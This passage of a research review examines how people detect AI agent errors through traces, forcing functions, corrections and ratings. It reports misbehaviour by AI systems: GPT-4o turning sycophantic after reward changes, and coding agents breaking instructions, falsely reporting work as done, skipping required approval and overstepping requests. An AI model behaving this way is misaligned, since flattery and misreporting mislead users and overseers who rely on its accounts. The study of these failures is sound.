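To notice a mistake during or after the work, a user needs a usable account of what the agent did. Most agents provide a trace, which is a running list of the agent's steps with explanations and often screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of how well people find errors in traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

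The study began with Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that works in a web browser. It already combines several of the designs discussed here. The user can edit the plan before work starts and take over the browser at any time, and must approve irreversible actions. Participants ran three tasks at once, as people with an agent might do in practice. The person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 16 of the 31 attempts that reached an answer without running out of time or hitting a technical fault.

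The worst results came from a task that involved comparing the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. An approval gate that is triggered only by irreversible actions does not catch this kind of error, because estimating a price doesn't delete or send anything.

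When an approval gate brought participants back to a task, some wanted to be able to propose an alternative as well as approve or reject the action. Without that option, a user who sees that an action is nearly right may have to approve it with its flaw or stop useful work.

The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family wanted no guest passes. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct.

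| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Of the displays, the flowchart focused most on the agent's process, and participants did worst with it when the answer was wrong. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked sensible, and one wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable." People can miss a mistake in one step when the sequence as a whole is logical, just as they can when a plan is good.

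However, the differences between the displays are weak evidence. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also came with its own tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier tasks. Participants took over two minutes longer on average with the specification, and the extra checking time may partly explain why they did better with it.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and tested it with 12 new people. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

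Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) with the original display and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new one. Calculations from the published percentages and average confidence scores show that the new display did not help them catch more errors, as they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The improvement came entirely from right answers, two of which they wrongly rejected with the original display and none with the new one.

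It did help them work faster. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Across all answers, they saved much less time, about 12 seconds out of 233.

Confidence rose in the wrong place. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 with the original display and 4.82 with the new one. The researchers express such differences as Hedges' *g*:

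*g* ≈ (average with new display − average with original display) / standard deviation,

with a small correction because the samples are small. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The increase in misplaced confidence had a *g* of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. For accuracy, *g* was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Twelve people were too few to rule out either a real improvement in accuracy or some harm.

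The display's design may explain the extra confidence. It marked completed requirements with green ticks, which the researchers prepared by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside the error. A summary based on an agent's account of its work can look like an independent check.

Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have evened out accuracy between the displays. It also means the study may overstate how many errors people would find in ordinary use, where redoing the task would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

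### Failures that people can see

The errors in these studies were hard to catch partly because there was no visible sign of them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested the effect of a visible failure by having 36 participants complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent produced correct code. In others it produced code with a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks required before the participant's work could be accepted. In the remaining tasks the defect made those checks fail, so the participant could see that something was wrong.

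Participants readily identified faulty code after a visible failure, but they often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Many had looked at the code before approving it. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem. Others never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, or saw it and misread it.

When a function works on ordinary inputs but fails on a rare one, a user who tests it on an ordinary input becomes more confident in it, although the test could not have found the fault. An effective check would give a different result if the code were wrong, and choosing one requires some idea of what might have gone wrong. The pilots had the same difficulty when they looked only at the instruments that confirmed their expectations.

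The researchers recorded where participants looked, how they used the interface and bodily signals such as heart rate. They distinguish between feeling vigilant, behaving as if one is checking, and checking in a way that can reveal a problem. This matters to companies that judge oversight by activity, because they can't tell from a log alone whether a user who opened a file, scrolled through it and ran some code before approving it tested the part that was wrong.

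Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and their answers suggest why people stop making the effort. One person checked an AI's work at first and handed over more once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another knowingly skipped checks and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Several realised only after an output went wrong that they had been careless. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, but the interviews couldn't show how long such care lasts.

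Visible failures are useful because they help people notice when to check more carefully. If an agent shows 60 approval requests that look identical, users can't tell from their appearance that the fifty-ninth action is different. Automatic tests can alert users to the faults they detect, but a passed test can also reassure people when there is a defect it couldn't find.

### People with their own files at stake

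None of these experiments put the participants' own data or money at serious risk, and this could have affected the results in either direction.

People who approve actions on their own documents have more reason to be careful than paid testers do. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, and one would not directly use an AI's output for high-priority work. Owners also know things that a paid tester can't, such as which file in a shared folder is the signed contract. For both reasons, Anthropic's 13.6% may be too low for owners.

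Everyday conditions also make checking harder. Study participants have set aside time to take part, but the owner of the folder may be in a meeting when a request arrives. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study wanted a quicker way to check because they wouldn't spend as much effort in daily life, especially on unimportant tasks. A one-hour lab session also can't reproduce months of use in which an agent almost never does anything harmful.

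In most of these experiments the planted problems were too common, as they usually are in such studies. Every descent in Olson and Sarter's simulator contained a conflict, and half the answers in the final test of Magentic-UI's trace were wrong. But the pilots still missed many conflicts, and participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version of the trace, so the rarity of errors alone can't explain why people fail to catch them.

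Whether a request is worth making depends heavily on what share of harmful actions owners catch, which is uncertain. In the earlier calculation, where the user caught 14%, a request paid for itself if a harmful action would cost at least about $2,400. That threshold falls to about $670 if owners catch half of the harmful actions, and rises to about $6,700 if they catch only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions.

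Testing people in their own projects would give a better estimate. Anthropic's method could be adapted for this, because it changes only the text of a request and never runs the dangerous command. Users would have to agree beforehand to see occasional false requests, without knowing when they would appear. Knowing about the test could still change how they behave. Some might read every request more carefully to catch the false ones, while others might approve a dangerous command because they mistook it for a test.

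## Experiments that make people think before accepting an answer

An approval gate makes users answer, but they can answer without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people reason before they can accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. To slow that reasoning down, clinicians have used checklists, taken "diagnostic time-outs" and explicitly ruled out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that taking such steps at the moment of decision improves diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias does.

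Designers of AI systems have adapted the idea in several ways. A system can make users decide before they see its answer, so that the answer doesn't steer their first judgement. It can withhold the answer until they ask for it, since people sometimes resist advice they didn't request. It can make them wait, which gives them time to form their own view. It can also show only part of an explanation and leave them to work out the rest, or ask them a question about the answer before they can accept it.

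### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs (deciding first, asking and waiting) with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, such as a vegetable in place of rice. They made each choice from a list of about ten options.

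Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw an AI's suggested replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. One version also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, participants saw the same suggestions and estimates only after making their own choice, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds. Each participant tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

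The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be wrong on three of every 12 questions. On those questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something that contained few.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
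| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The three forcing designs cut overreliance on the AI in choosing the ingredient from 64% to 48%, with no significant difference among them. But people working alone did far better on the same questions, so even with a forcing step, the AI's mistakes led many participants away from an answer they would probably have found by themselves. For the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

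Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions, which suggests that it also made participants miss some questions they would otherwise have got right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with simple explanations and 67% with a forcing design. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points.

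That estimate is rough, because a five-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a benefit found with a very error-prone AI will carry over to a good one. With a better AI, a forcing step may be worthwhile mainly where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited, because in more than 55% of the questions those people had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is a normal way to remove careless answers from an online experiment, but careless users are among the people a forcing function is meant for, and the results provide little evidence about them.

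### Ratings, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is mostly that participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. This correlation could partly reflect differences between people, since someone who trusts AI will follow its mistakes more often whatever the design.

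Comparing the designs directly gives a milder result. On a five-point scale, participants on average rated the forcing designs as more complex than simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64). Trust was lower with the forcing designs (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Participants found the task about equally difficult with both. They liked the forcing designs somewhat less but didn't strongly dislike them in a session that lasted about 15 minutes.

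The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among participants who scored above the middle on this trait. Among those who scored lower, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became much better at choosing the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively, so the evidence that forcing helped one group more comes mainly from the full two-part decision, which was harder.

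People who enjoy effortful thinking were already doing better, making the fully correct choice on 44% of all questions, compared with 23% for the others. A forcing function that helps them more widens that gap, and its average effect overstates how much it protects everyone else. The people who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than simple explanations, while the other group's ratings hardly changed.

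Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might accept, and benefit from, stricter designs. They also suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where these are likely to improve the decision, which resembles a risk-based gate. Either approach requires the system to predict where a person will go wrong.

### Mixed results since 2021

Later trials show that forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, describes a study in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced the bias the AI's recommendations caused, and they failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The paper notes that the stronger results come from studies of single decisions, and nobody appears to have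 tested forcing functions against manipulation over a long conversation with an AI.

In a 2025 study, de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations, which show some of the AI's solution and leave the user to complete it. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, people accepted fewer wrong answers with a partial solution than with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. Hiding part of a solution makes people think, but it also removes information they could use to find mistakes.

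De Jong (2026), who led that study, adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants took up the invitation to think when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. A forcing function can give people time and a reason to think, but not the knowledge they need.

Another criticism, from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), is that the designs in the meal experiment explain only the machine's own choice, even though they withhold the recommendation at first. A doctor making a diagnosis, for example, might read a careful case for pneumonia and nothing about the alternatives. The paper proposes building support around the options the person is considering. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a similar approach, in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options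 but recommends none, so the person has to make the choice.

### People check when checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) help explain these mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is often a choice, though not always a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer or doing the task themselves against what they would gain by being right.

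The choice can be written as a comparison of three costs. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, as in the earlier calculations, but with the loss measured in minutes of effort. Let *s* be the time it takes to solve the problem alone and *v* the time it takes to check the AI's explanation. Then:

- accepting the answer unread costs *pL* on average
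- solving the problem alone costs *s*
- checking costs *v* + *ps*, because the user must still solve the problem if the answer turns out to be wrong.

This simple version assumes that checking always exposes any mistake and that people who work alone always succeed. Suppose an AI helps people find the way out of a maze and is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose also that a mistake matters as much to the user as ten minutes of work. The times below are invented.

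| Situation | Accept unread | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, route given in words | 2 min | 5 min | 4.5 min |
| Hard maze, route drawn on the maze | 2 min | 5 min | 1.5 min |
| Easy maze, route drawn on the maze | 2 min | 1 min | 0.7 min |
| Hard maze, route in words, mistakes three times as costly | 6 min | 5 min | 4.5 min |

In the hard maze, the user accepts the answer if the route is described in words but checks it if the route is drawn. In the easy maze, the drawing makes little difference because the user could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the route. If the penalty for a mistake is tripled, even the written route is worth checking.

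Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 participants, drawing the route on the maze reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in the small mazes, as predicted, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help.

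When written directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the drawing, participants did no better than with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the drawing turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents. In a final experiment, participants put a higher financial value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

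The same account suggests why explanations did so little in the meal experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking the AI's estimates for individual ingredients takes about as much effort as judging the meal directly, so the estimates save no work.

It also helps explain why some friction fails. An "Are you sure?" box adds the same few seconds whether or not the user has checked, so it slows every option without making checking more attractive. A compulsory wait does too, and it helps only if the user spends it thinking about the problem. Making users decide first removes most of the time saved by accepting the AI's answer unread, unless they enter a quick guess to get past the question. Partial explanations make checking slower, which may be why full ones worked better.

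The problem gets harder as AI becomes more accurate. If the AI in the example were wrong 1% of the time, users would lose an average of six seconds by accepting its answer, while checking even the drawn route would take more than 30. Checking would be worthwhile only if a mistake lost them more than 55 minutes. People who stop checking at that point may be making a sensible choice for themselves, but if somebody else bears the loss, users who ignore that loss will check too little.

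In the maze experiments, people could see that a route was wrong because it crossed a wall. Errors are often harder to see in ordinary use, where a language model can give fluent reasons for a false answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people rely more on the models' answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give the reader something to check, whereas a smooth explanation may only make the answer sound better.

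### Looking for the assumptions in a plan

A question can make an answer easier to check if it directs the user to the part most likely to be wrong. Plans are a natural place to try this, because asking for approval alone does little to ensure that the user has examined the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question with 214 people, who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them.

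In the assumptions exercise, participants chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had taken for granted, either by picking from suggested answers or by writing their own. In the what-if exercise, participants said which step was most critical and what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone reviewed the same five plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted error. For example, one plan for tidying up council meeting minutes left out an essential step. The researchers counted participants as overreliant if they accepted a faulty plan or draft in their written feedback.

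Ghosh and colleagues found that overreliance was lowest with the assumptions exercise and highest with the what-if exercise. This was the only significant difference between any two groups, so neither exercise differed significantly from the control. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most.

The researchers measured the size of the difference with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For two groups and a yes-or-no outcome,

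*V* = √(χ² / *n*),

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the results depart from what equal rates would produce, and *n* is the number of judgements. Here χ² was 10.25 and *V* was 0.19, which is a fairly small effect by the usual convention. If about half of all judgements were overreliant, it would correspond to a gap of roughly 19 percentage points between the two exercises. The test also treated the judgements as independent, although each person made three of them, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

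A second analysis, which accounted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite: the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions exercise than in the control group. But in this analysis feedback also appeared more accurate on the faulty plans, whereas the simple averages showed it was less accurate. The researchers may have coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round. If so, the assumptions exercise did beat the control. As published, the two analyses conflict, and the study is weak evidence that either exercise is better than a plain button.

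Participants found doing both exercises more demanding than doing only the assumptions exercise, but doing both did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the groups.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions exercise can help. One interviewee skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. During the exercise, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source document. The suggested answers probably made this easier, since recognising a doubtful assumption takes less work than imagining how a whole plan might fail. However, two interviewees found the exercise annoying or of no extra use, and its critics generally felt that the AI's reasoning was already clear.

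Participants rated the combined exercise as significantly more helpful than either exercise alone, although it did no better at reducing overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues say that users found the what-if exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but that difference was not significant. Of the 12 interviewees, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four preferred the what-if exercise.

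In the meal experiment, people tended to like the systems that misled them, and in this one they gave the best ratings to the exercise that took the most work. So a designer can't tell whether friction works by how much users dislike it.

A design that helps people catch mistakes in an experiment may stop working over time. De Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested forcing functions in single sessions, and that people who meet the same question repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking. Bainbridge described the same problem in plant operators, who could write down readings without noticing them. Workplaces also add pressures that experiments leave out. Staff with productivity targets have little time to reflect, and a company can switch to a rival tool that gives the same answers without the questions. Hospitals have long forced doctors to stop and think, and their records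 give a better idea of what happens over months.

### Whether the effort preserves skill

Thinking through problems could help people stay able to judge an AI's work, a benefit that no single decision would reveal. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how using AI to learn something new affects that ability in programmers. They randomly divided 52 mostly junior engineers into two groups of 26. All knew the programming language Python, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. One group had an AI assistant, and the other had only documentation and web search. Both groups completed two programming tasks and then took a quiz.

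The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and says it was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). People also need this skill to supervise a coding agent. The AI group finished a few minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

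InfoQ (2026), another technology site, reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. This fits the idea that mental effort preserves skill but doesn't establish it, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Shen and Tamkin compared having AI with not having it. They did not test whether a forcing function would make engineers who had the AI write their code learn as much as those who asked about concepts.

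A fairer test would randomly give some learners an assistant that withholds code until they have tried to explain the problem, then test everyone without AI some weeks later. The delay is needed because a quiz taken straight after a task can't measure how much people retain. The test would exclude AI because de Jong warns that professionals who reflect only when a system prompts them may never form the habit themselves, and would lose both the AI's help and the prompts if the tool were taken away.

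## Evidence on ratings, corrections and undo

Feedback loops require effort from users after they accept an answer, whereas forcing functions require it before. In the shared-folder task, a user who moves a misfiled contract back to its place repairs that one output. The correction may also change the agent's later behaviour, so that it leaves signed contracts alone. Even if the agent learns nothing, the user may feel more in control. None of these effects necessarily makes the user more likely to notice the next mistake.

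### Control makes people accept a system

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and paid a bonus for accurate forecasts. Most participants could choose whether to rely on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

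The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by up to two percentiles, and 71% when the limit was 10. A replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), found a similar gap, with 73.9% choosing the model when they could adjust it and 51.1% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

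These results concern people's willingness to use a model, not their vigilance in correcting it. In the first two studies, participants chose whether to use the model before seeing any of its forecasts. Those who could adjust the forecasts did better because more of them relied on the model, which was better at forecasting than they were. Vigilant users would have changed the bad forecasts and left the good ones alone.

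A rough calculation suggests that they didn't. Suppose users move forecasts by an average of *d* percentiles, and a share *r* of that movement is towards the right answer. If they never overshoot, then

change in average error = *d*(1 − 2*r*).

Random adjustments, with *r* at 50%, would leave the error unchanged. In a third study, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 5.04 on average and ended with an average error of 17.90, compared with 18.20 for people who chose to leave the forecasts alone. The difference could easily be chance, and taken at face value it implies an *r* of about 53%. People who chose to adjust without any limit had an average error of 20.25.

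Being able to adjust a model may even lead people to stop checking it. In the same study, 30% of those who could adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Part of that gap may instead exist because the people who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, and so had never seen how inaccurate theirs would be.

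Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, come closer to measuring vigilance because they looked at which recommendations people changed. In their online experiment with 292 participants, being able to monitor and adjust recommendations raised the preference for an algorithm over an equally accurate person by seven percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and allowing adjustments made the resulting decisions less accurate.

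### Correcting mistakes can lower trust

Dietvorst and colleagues gave people the option of making changes, but people who have to correct a system may come to trust it less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs. All participants said whether each result was right. About half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

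In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who fixed the system's mistakes trusted it less and judged it less accurate than people who didn't. This was true whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. The researchers suggest that people remember mistakes more easily when they have spent time fixing them.

The experiment didn't test whether lower trust makes people less complacent and helps them catch more errors. Participants had to judge every photograph, so they couldn't skip any out of complacency, and the mistakes were easy to see. Too little trust in a good system may also lead users to waste time on needless checks or stop using it.

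The effect looks weaker in later work by the same researchers. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) combined part of the original data with new participants, 107 people in all, to separate fixing boxes from believing that the system was learning. People who fixed boxes viewed the system's changes over time more negatively than people who only marked results right or wrong. However, the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not significant, and it made no difference whether people thought the system was learning.

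In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the system classified textbook passages as history or computer science. Some participants corrected its list of the five words that mattered most, but this had no significant effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so changing it feels less like fixing an error. That is plausible, but these experiments also differed from the earlier one in material and length.

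Participants in both text experiments came to believe that the system was becoming more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time throughout. This happened whether or not they gave feedback. The result is more worrying because users who believe that a system is improving have a reason to check it less.

### People expect their corrections to work

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found the same optimism in two experiments, each with 180 people, published in 2020 as *No Explainability without Accountability*. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails into hockey and baseball with the help of a model. Some saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had influenced the model most. Some could also correct the model's label or suggest better words.

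When the model was right about 76% of the time, explanations increased people's frustration and the chance to give feedback reduced it. People were therefore most frustrated when an explanation exposed poor reasoning and they had no way to respond to it. When the model was right about 94% of the time, people were less frustrated overall, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected their frustration.

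Feedback raised trust in the weaker model, whereas it had lowered trust in the 2020 face-detection experiment. Timing may explain the difference. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback after they had reviewed all the emails, so they were rating a model they expected to improve. The people who fixed boxes around faces had already seen the supposedly improved system, including its mistakes. The two studies agree more closely on perceived accuracy. People who suggested words to the weaker model also judged it less accurate than people who gave no feedback.

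The researchers then showed participants an email that the weaker model had misclassified and asked how the model would label it now. The model had learned nothing from the participants, but 82% of those who had given feedback expected it to get the email right, as did 53% of those who had given none. Some in the second group thought that the model would learn from its mistakes by itself.

When the researchers applied participants' feedback after the study, the model's average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. The more accurate version was still wrong about one time in seven. Users who assume that a correction has solved the problem may stop looking for the remaining mistakes.

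### How ratings reach training

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer can affect later answers through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The developer sets the weight of each signal.

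The weights matter because an answer can please users without being good. In a simplified version with two signals, let *w* be the weight on user ratings:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality score + *w* × rating score.

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the weight on ratings, *w*, is 0.2 and the rest is on quality, the candid answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.58. If *w* is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Training starts to favour flattery once *w* passes 0.375, though nobody intended it.

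Something similar seems to have happened to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after the release started.

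The episode doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings caused. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking by itself, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Ratings also failed as a safety check. They can't reliably reveal that training went wrong when the model was trained to earn good ratings. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among other measures. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users seemed to like the new version.

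Ratings are also biased because they come only from people who choose to give them and reflect only what those people notice. OpenAI doesn't say what share of answers users rate, so these numbers are invented. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and users notice 30 of those. They give a thumbs-down to 10% of the answers they know are wrong and a thumbs-up to 2% of the rest. That produces 3 thumbs-down and about 19 thumbs-up, so about 13% of ratings are negative. If the model becomes more persuasive and users notice only 15 of the wrong answers, the negative share falls to about 7%, so ratings improve even though the model makes as many mistakes as before.

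### How developers correct coding agents

A written correction carries more information than a thumbs-down. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, divides users' objections into corrections that add information or redirect the agent, rejections of its work, and reports that something is broken. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined sessions from an earlier release of this collection with others that developers had published, 20,574 in total. They used an AI model to search the sessions for "misalignment", which here means a breakdown that became visible when the developer objected. The model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

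The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. An episode could fall into both groups. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after users had repeatedly told them to stop. Others marked tasks as finished without the approval the user had required.

The consequences were usually mild. In about 90.5% of the episodes, only effort or trust was lost, and 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. These shares are approximate, since the AI model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. They also leave out any harm that developers never noticed or repaired without mentioning.

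Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 3% it corrected itself, and in the rest the developer took over. The definition of an episode partly guarantees this result, because a mistake that the agent corrected before anyone objected wouldn't normally count. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that agents depend on human correction.

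Corrections often failed to prevent further problems. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without one. The same kinds of problem also tended to recur. Agents may not have retained the corrections, but the pattern could also arise because some projects are harder and some developers are quicker to complain.

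A low rate of corrections can't show that an agent needs less supervision. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but it could have fallen because agents improved or because developers checked less closely. Sessions in a terminal, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, had 0.05 episodes per message, compared with 0.13 in code editors. But when agents in a terminal caused damage, it spread beyond the project to outside systems more often (7.8% of cases against 1.6%).

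### Undo instead of asking first

Developers were most likely to take over when an agent had done more than they had asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than explaining to the agent what it should reverse. Many interface designers would use undo instead of approval requests.

In the 2007 *A List Apart* article *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*, the interface designer Aza Raskin argued that programs should offer undo instead of warnings. People who close documents all day learn to close the window and click "OK" in one movement, so by the time they realise their mistake, the work is gone. Louder warnings only make them want to dismiss the message faster. Some programs try to break the habit by requiring an unusual response, as the game Guild Wars did when it made players type a character's name before deleting it. Raskin objected that people then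 concentrate on the typing and still don't ask themselves whether they want to delete anything. He recommended accepting that slips will happen and making them easy to reverse. Gmail did this by offering to undo each deletion and keeping deleted messages in the trash.

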